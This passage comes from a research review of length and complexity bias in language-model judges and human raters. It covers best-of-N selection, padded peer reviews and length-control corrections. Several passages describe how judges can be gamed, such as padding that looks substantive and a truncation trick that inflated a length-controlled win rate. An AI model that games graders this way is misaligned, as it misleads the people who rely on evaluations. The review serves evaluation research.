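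These figures assume that the judge treats an added feature like one that was there from the start. Whether it does depends on what the author adds. In pairs of answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the one with authoritative-sounding elaboration every time but penalised obvious filler, so an author exploiting that judge would need padding that looks like substance.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

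A laboratory that generates many proposals and tests only the highest-scoring one is selecting for everything that raises the score. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length, merit is unrelated to length, and both scores and lengths follow bell curves. A proposal that scores one standard deviation above the mean is then, on average, 0.2 standard deviations longer than the mean. For the top-scored proposal,

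average extra length = 0.2 × expected top score

where both are in standard deviations above the mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected top score among n proposals as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

| Proposals in the pool | Expected top score | Extra length of the top proposal |
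|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

If proposals average 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 300, the winner from a pool of two is about 34 words longer than average, and the winner from a pool of 100 is about 150 words longer. The extra length grows more slowly as the pool gets larger, but it can build up if a system imitates the winners when it writes its next batch. If each new batch were centred on the last winner's length and varied as much as before, four rounds with 100 proposals each would add about 600 words. Training a chatbot against a biased reward model repeats the selection in a similar way.

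Selection magnifies sensitivity to merit by the same factor. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts had better answers in general.

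Only the 0.27 correlation helps in choosing between answers. In the bell-curve model, picking the top-scored answer would bring 27% of the improvement possible with a perfect judge. Landesberg found 21%, probably in part because the judge gave tied scores in about two thirds of comparisons.

When scores correlate at 0.27 with merit and 0.2 with length, the top-scored of 100 proposals is 0.68 standard deviations above average in merit and 0.50 above average in length. Removing the effect of length from the scores would raise the merit figure only to 0.69. A small length bias therefore reduces the merit of the top-scored proposal very little, as long as length varies independently of merit.

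Length bias does more harm if authors pad on purpose. If length itself causes the correlation between length and score, making a proposal two standard deviations longer raises its score by 0.4 standard deviations. In a pool of 100 proposals, this increases its chance of coming first from 1% to about 2.6%.

In practice, chosen answers can get only modestly longer as the number of candidates grows. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model to pick the best of many answers from a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. The chosen answer averaged 246 words with 16 candidates, 253 with 64 and 265 with 256. With a second chatbot, the average rose only from 263 to 267. In the bell-curve model, more than 60% of the drift in length at 256 candidates would already be present at 16, so these increases probably leave out most of it. The paper doesn't give the average length of all the candidates,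 which would show the full effect.

Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a simple idea is slightly better than a complex one, with m = 0.2, but the judge gives the complex idea a bonus of 0.32. A single verdict is right about 45% of the time. Averaging 100 independent impressions removes most of the noise but leaves the bonus, so the verdict is right only about 12% of the time.

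Xu and colleagues found a similar limit in their pools of 30 answers. Even after comparing every pair in both orders, the five judges with the clearest bias towards elaboration identified only 50% to 80% of the best answers on average.

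## Whether human evaluators are a sound standard

Many model judges are trained on human choices, and researchers commonly check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. If people also favour long or complicated text, a judge with the same bias will pass that check. Experiments show that people sometimes reward padding and meaningless mathematics, though they tend to dislike needlessly difficult wording.

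### Padded peer reviews

The best evidence about length comes from a randomised trial at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, which Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) describe in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They took one review of each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand without adding information. For example, they repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the form's multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then asked 458 researchers who had reviewed other papers at the conference to rate one review each, randomly assigning them either the original or the padded version.

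The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. If we draw one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version has the higher rating 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%). The figure was 65% for ordinary reviewers and 61% for the 124 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, so seniority made little difference.

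Evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, using a five-point scale.

| Criterion | Padded version rated higher | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the required aspects | 71% | +0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 60% | +0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations | 59% | +0.31 |
| Understands the paper | 57% | +0.25 |

Part of the rise in coverage is defensible, because a review with the abstract pasted in contains a full summary of the paper. But copying an abstract doesn't show that the reviewer understood the paper, and repeating a criticism doesn't support it. The trial used only ten reviews and one style of padding, and its interval reflects variation among evaluators, not among reviews. The ratings had no consequences, so the evaluators may have read less carefully than they otherwise would.

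People may favour long reviews because length is usually a reasonable sign of quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found that people slightly disliked chatbot answers with added padding, jargon and similar features. Their readers saw the answers with and without these features side by side, while each evaluator in the peer-review trial saw only one version of a review. Repetition may be easier to notice next to a version without it. If so, people who score proposals one at a time would be more likely to reward padding.

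### Meaningless mathematics and needlessly long words

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether mathematics impresses readers even when it makes no sense. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two published abstracts, one about food sharing and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. One of the two, chosen at random, had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

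| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall gain from adding the meaningless equation is small, at about 0.22 standard deviations. People with technical degrees showed no sign of it, and their 95% interval, from about −6 to +3, excludes a gain as large as the overall average. The effect was at least as strong even among people who had read more than 100 research reports. Eriksson suggests that readers without mathematical training can't tell that the equation is meaningless, but he didn't test this explanation. Experts who judge machine-learning proposals mostly have technical degrees, so they would probably notice an absurd equation, but they could still overrate mathematics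 that is correct but unnecessary.

Difficult wording, by contrast, lowered ratings in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, by Oppenheimer (2006). In a preliminary poll of 110 Stanford students, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he replaced some or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate-school application essays with their longest synonyms and asked 71 students whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 to 7, the original essays averaged 0.67, those with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1. The article reports the difference among the three versions as significant, but its test statistic (F = 2.46) is below the usual threshold.

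Mechanically replacing short words with long ones can also produce bad prose, which would lower ratings for a different reason. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Among 85 students, those who read the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. The difference, 0.44 standard deviations, is right at the threshold for statistical significance. The students rated the author rather than the research, and the experiments changed which words were used but not how many.

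In the three studies, padding and a senseless equation raised people's ratings but long words lowered them, so the studies don't show that people generally prefer complexity. Expert scores in the Research Excellence Framework study also rose much less with difficult language than ChatGPT's did. A model judge could overrate padding as people do and have a separate bias toward difficult prose.

### People and model judges compared

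Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, compared how people and three model judges evaluated spoken replies from conversational systems. They kept 1,602 human comparisons after quality checks and measured how often each kind of judge preferred the reply that lasted longer.

| Judge | Chose the longer reply (95% interval) | Longer minus shorter, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6 to 59.3) | +12.9 |
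| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1 to 53.9) | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2 to 59.0) | +14.2 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7 to 60.6) | +17.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue length more than people do, citing the 17.3 points. But that is the highest of the three models' figures, and its interval overlaps the human one. The three models average 11.9 points, slightly below the human figure. The replies also differed in quality, so both people's and models' preference for longer replies may be partly justified.

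An earlier study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), found that people and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, people slightly more strongly. It collected verdicts from GPT-4 and from three people per pair on 21,690 pairs of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened beyond 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

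People and GPT-4 had similar preferences for length but judged differently in other ways. When the human annotators had marked both answers as containing invented information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Choosing longer answers at a similar rate therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace human readers.

### Experts predicting experiments

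Human evaluators' preferences matter less if the evaluators can still tell which research ideas will work. Wen and colleagues tested this with 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics such as reasoning and alignment. Of the researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic, and the rest had read widely on it. They cast 222 valid votes on 45 pairs of ideas, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair.

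The trained system judged 29 pairs correctly (64.4%), while the experts' majority vote got 22 right (48.9%). Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' total to 27 (60.0%), but this overstates their accuracy because the researchers identified the best experts from their scores on the same pairs.

With so few pairs, the system's lead is uncertain. If its mistakes were unrelated to the experts', a gap of seven pairs in either direction would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The result is better evidence that experts find the task hard than that the system is superior. Human experts and models also did poorly on *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, where the experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26%.

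The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues also agreed with each other less than the reported figure suggests. Their votes matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time, but each vote helps to form the majority it is compared with. If five people toss coins, they split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 with probabilities of 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16, so their average match with their own majority is

(1/16 × 100%) + (5/16 × 80%) + (10/16 × 60%) = 68.75%

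The experts were only about six points above that. An average match of 75.1% means two experts chose the same idea in roughly 55% to 63% of cases, compared with 50% from guessing.

Wen and colleagues also looked at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. They report that the complexity often misled the experts but not the system, which would suggest that technical training doesn't protect people from being impressed by mathematics. They don't state how many of the 45 pairs were of this kind. Even if half were, a score of 50% on about 22 pairs would have a 95% interval from roughly 29% to 71%. The finding justifies a larger test, but it can't establish how strong the experts' bias is.

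### What agreement with people rewards

Model judges can agree with experts at least as often as experts agree with each other and still make the same mistakes as the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with relevant graduate training compared pairs of machine-written research reports. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while a model judge agreed with an individual person 68% of the time.

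That 68% agreement is close to the highest a judge could reach. If a share q of experts prefers one report, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 58% when q is 0.70. A judge that always sided with the majority would then agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, and no judge could do better. The 68% is uncertain (95% interval 54% to 80%) because there were only ten pairs of reports. But to reach the maximum, a judge must predict which report most experts prefer, even if they prefer it for its length.

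Agreement with people can even rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose experiments have settled which idea is better in each of 100 pairs, and the better idea has the longer proposal in 50 of them. People choose correctly in 38 of those 50 pairs and in 25 of the other 50, so they choose the longer proposal 63 times. In the signal detection model, this corresponds to a length bonus of about 0.36, roughly what the 64% in the peer-review trial implies. Now compare two judges, assuming the second one's mistakes are unrelated to people's.

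| Judge | Agrees with people | Agrees with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer proposal | 63% | 50% |
| Right in 80% of both kinds of pair | 58% | 80% |

A developer who chose between these judges by their agreement with people would pick the one that only counts words. In the study by Wen and colleagues, even a judge that perfectly reproduced the expert panel's majority verdicts would have picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs.

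*WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka et al., 2026) compared automatic ways to score peer reviews and found a similar conflict between standards. On 509 reviews, word count had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of objectivity, higher than the 0.18 for a measure of how well a review's evidence supports its claims. A model trained on the human ratings had the highest correlation, at 0.49. But on a different set of 1,000 reviews, the trained model gave inadequate reviews higher scores than adequate ones, while the evidence measure put the two groups in the right order.

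This is weak evidence against the human ratings, because a language model decided which reviews were adequate, and a review can be objective without being adequate. The trained model also gave lower scores when Mori and colleagues padded reviews with summaries of the reviews' own content, with the score falling from 1.68 to 1.05. A model can therefore learn from human ratings without learning to reward padding.

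Measured outcomes, where they exist, are a stronger standard than human ratings, and they can show when a preference for detail is justified. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* analysed 299 attempts to repeat published studies and found that the original reports of studies that replicated tended to use more detailed and complex language, even after adjusting for features of the study and its authors. A judge would therefore have had some reason to favour such reports. Human ratings alone couldn't have revealed this, since they would be the same whether or not detail predicted replication.

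### Where human preference is part of merit

One reply is that for some purposes, human preference is the only thing to measure. If we want to know which explanation is easier to follow, readers' judgments are the evidence, and no experiment on the underlying idea could show that they were wrong. Watts and colleagues noticed that people tended to prefer answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples. Examples make an answer longer, but they can also make it easier to understand, and preferring it for that reason isn't a mistake. An AI judge trained to ignore length completely might undervalue such answers.

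The reply also applies to parts of a research proposal, such as the detailed plan a researcher needs to carry out the idea. Expert preference is a reasonable standard for judging whether that plan is clear and usable, but a poor one for judging whether the method will work.

Even for writing, the reply doesn't justify every preference. Besides saying which reviews they liked, evaluators in the peer-review trial rated how well the reviewer understood the paper. They gave padded reviews higher ratings on this too, although the padding added no information about what the reviewer had understood.

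## Whether length can be corrected for without discarding merit

Some corrections for length bias adjust a judge's verdicts afterwards, and others change what the judge reads or how it decides. Longer texts are often better, so a correction that removes every effect of length will also remove some of the credit they deserve.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known adjustment comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as GPT-4's reference answers. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

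probability that the chatbot wins = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The model term is the chatbot's general advantage over the reference model, and the question term allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where the regression estimates φ separately for each chatbot. The tanh function levels off, so a hundred extra words matter less when an answer is already much longer. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all 805 questions gives the length-controlled win rate.

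Suppose that on one question the model and question terms add up to −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the chatbot wins with probability logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked the same chatbots for concise answers and for very detailed ones.

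| Chatbot | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The adjustment removed most of the effect of these prompts for GPT-4 Preview and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the range of win rates narrowed only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it widened from 5 to 6. Dubois and colleagues report a larger improvement, from 25% to 10%, because they divide the spread by the average win rate, which the adjustment raised for most chatbots. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for detail can produce a better answer.

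The adjusted ranking also agreed better with votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar regression to human votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four features to the model that converts votes into rankings: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the model divides the difference between the two answers by their total, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than one between 500 and 520.

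Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. If one unit of the length feature is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes against an answer from an equally strong model. Controlling for all four features lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

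The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length, more than three times as large as when length was included. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so some of the effect first attributed to lists was attributed to length once the regression included it. The length coefficient might shrink in the same way if the regression included a measure of how complete each answer was. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, and proposes randomised trials to address it.

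Other leaderboards have adopted or extended the method. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time. But in August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would show uncontrolled rankings by default, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

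### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues, who argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information, proposed comparing answers of similar length instead. Their version of AlpacaEval, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a chatbot's answer with the reference from the same band.

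They tested both methods on the concise and detailed GPT-4 answers from their experiment on information mass, again with people judging the same pairs.

| Answers | People, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

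Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rates with people's verdicts on the ordinary references and find an average difference of 16 points. That comparison is unfair because the regression estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. People's verdicts on the matched references are a closer comparison, and they differ from the length-controlled rates by about 6 points on average.

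The regression still seems to have over-corrected. People ranked the detailed, relevant and logical answers first with either set of references, but the regression put them below the answers that were only detailed, and slightly below the 50% scored by GPT-4's ordinary answers.

Matching also shows how much of a system's improvement depends on length. TÜLU 2 is a family of chatbots, some of which had further training on human preferences that made their answers about 40% longer. This training raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, where the references were similar in length to the answers. The smallest model gained 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching for length.

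However, the bands are wide, so a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. This may be one reason the concise answers still lost most of their comparisons. The method also can't penalise a 900-word answer for being longer than the question needs, because the reference is just as long. A reference written to a set length may also leave out something important or include filler.

### Instructions, rubrics and reasoning

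The easiest way to correct the judge itself is to instruct it to ignore length. The instruction doesn't specify how much credit to take away, and judges respond to it differently. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and five current models penalised it, all under the same instruction.

*Judging the Judges* compared several other changes to a minimal prompt. One added a rubric with five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Another required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A third presented the answers in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie, and a combined version used all three changes. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs, and their net preference for the longer answer on the study's 50 padded pairs.

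| Judge | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, combined | Preference for padding, minimal prompt | Preference for padding, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

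The combined version improved agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after adjusting for the study's 20 comparisons. Llama's gain of 4.5 points is not significant after the adjustment. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this gain remains significant after the adjustment. The rubric alone changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points and had no significant effect for any judge.

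None of these prompt changes reliably reduced length bias. Under the combined version, four of the five judges moved towards the padded answer. With 50 pairs, each shift is uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that a more careful prompt makes a judge indifferent to padding. A rubric that asks about completeness may even draw the judge's attention to the extra text.

Some of the gain in agreement may come from ties. 24% of the human verdicts were ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie in 4% of pairs with the minimal prompt and 16% with the combined version. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, asking in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. But reasoning raised Claude's accuracy there from 74% to 87%. Apparently, it helped Claude recognise merit but did not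 reduce its tendency to favour padding.

### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues tried to correct judges of research ideas by giving them a separate description of each idea's style. A small model, called an extractor, reads the proposal and writes a note on its kind of style, how far that style departs from neutral prose, and what the judge should disregard. The judge then reads the note and the original proposal.

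To train the extractor, they first gave the judge an ideal note and recorded the probability of each possible response. They then adjusted the extractor, but not the judge, until the extractor's notes produced similar probabilities. For comparison, they asked judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, and had a large general-purpose model write the notes without special training.

| Method | Style index (lower is better) | Better version scores higher | Sound plain idea beats weak persuasive one |
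|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes by a general-purpose model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes by the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

These are averages over four general-purpose judges and three settings. Prompting the judge to consider style had little effect on average, but it helped some judges and hurt others. Without literature, the prompt raised the share of pairs in which the better version scored higher from 0.51 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5-27B and lowered it from 0.76 to 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

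The general-purpose model's notes nearly doubled the style index, which Ji and colleagues interpret as over-correction. A judge that has read a warning about grand language may mark down a sound idea for its wording. Such a judge will do well on the last measure, because the weak idea in each pair is the one with persuasive language. For example, with these notes Qwen3.5-4B chose the sound plain idea every time, but the share of ordinary pairs in which it scored the better version higher fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

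The trained extractor avoided that trade-off, but it mainly improved the substance measures rather than reducing style bias. The average style index improved only because of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge. Across the other three judges, the index worsened slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46, while the two substance measures improved from 0.62 to 0.82 and from 0.70 to 0.88. For Qwen3.5-27B, the style index got worse in all three settings.

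The improvement in recognising substance is large, but it needs testing on proposals from another source. If the extractor learned to recognise how a language model writes hollow or flawed versions, its notes could reveal which idea is weak, but that skill might not transfer to bad ideas that people or models seriously propose.

### When removing length removes merit

Suppose a user asks how to tell whether a year is a leap year, and a judge compares two answers.

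> Short: A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4.

> Long: A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

The long answer has 29 words and the short one has 12. The extra words make the long answer complete, while the short one would wrongly make 2100 a leap year. If the judge scores them 8 and 5, and a correction subtracts three points from the long answer because answers 17 words longer usually score three points higher, the two answers tie, even though the judge was right to prefer the long one.

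Comparing the answers at equal length doesn't help much either. We would have to cut the exception from the long answer or add something to the short one, and either change could alter the quality that the judge is supposed to measure.

The amount of merit lost in correcting for length depends on how closely the two are correlated. Suppose a judge's score equals merit plus half of length, with both measured in standard deviations. A full correction removes everything in the score that length can predict, including the part of merit that correlates with length.

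| Correlation of length with merit | Uncorrected score's correlation with merit | Corrected score's correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

For this judge, the correction helps if the correlation between length and merit is below about 0.37 and hurts if it is higher. Subtracting half of length would recover merit perfectly in every row, but we can't tell from the scores alone that half is the right amount.

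Dubois and colleagues exploited the same weakness by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the reference and about as long. Short answers then lost and full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the system would do well if its answers were longer. Its win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the model term can't explain the results. This reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. A simpler method, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the reference, was far more vulnerable, and the same trick raised the win rate by about 41 points.

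### Checking a correction against known outcomes

Defenders of these corrections can reply that developers can test for over-correction. If experiments or answer keys have established which text is better, a developer can compare the judge's accuracy before and after the correction.

Suppose a judge is right in 45 of 50 pairs where the longer text deserves to win and 30 of 50 where the shorter one does. A mild correction changes these figures to 42 and 36, so the total rises from 75 to 78 and the correction is worthwhile. A stronger one changes them to 34 and 38. The total then falls to 72 because the judge rejects too many longer texts that deserve to win, even though the accuracy gap between the two groups has narrowed from 30 percentage points to 8 in the opposite direction.

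This reply is sound where such labels exist. Wen and colleagues, and Mule and colleagues, collected pairs of research ideas. One set of these pairs could be used to choose the strength of the correction and another to test it. However, the result would apply only to similar ideas. A correction that suits published methods may be too weak for a pool of proposals that authors have padded on purpose.

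The improved correlation with Chatbot Arena is a weaker check, because Arena's human voters also favour longer answers. Agreement between two rankings of chatbots also doesn't show that the verdicts on individual answers improved, since errors can cancel out across the 805 questions.

### Which correction suits which task

Regression is a reasonable way to correct chatbot rankings for length. Each system has hundreds of verdicts from which to estimate the effect of length, and the correction doesn't lower any individual answer's score. Publishing the ranking with and without the correction, as Arena does, lets readers see which systems' ranks depend on it. Length-matched references are better for finding out whether a new training method improved a chatbot's answers or only lengthened them.

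For grading individual answers, the judge should instead focus on content, using a list of the points each answer should contain and an official answer where one exists. A regression would penalize a student whose answer was longer because it was complete. The general rubric in *Judging the Judges* had little effect, but Lin's exam experiment supports more specific guidance, since judges were much worse at separating good answers from bad ones without the official answer. The list should also include deductions for false statements, so that a long answer can't gain marks by including every plausible claim.

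Research proposals have no official answer, and their length is partly under the author's control. The safest first step is to put every proposal into the same format with the same word limit before judging, much as Xin and colleagues did for their benchmark. This removes most of the room for padding and leaves the method intact, provided someone checks a sample for lost details. Judging the core method separately from the experimental plan would also let a thorough plan count towards feasibility without raising the judge's estimate of how well the method works.

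None of these steps corrects a preference for complexity, because a complicated method can fit within the same word limit as a simple one. To measure that preference, a laboratory would need to test both the complicated ideas its judge chose and some of the simple ones it rejected.
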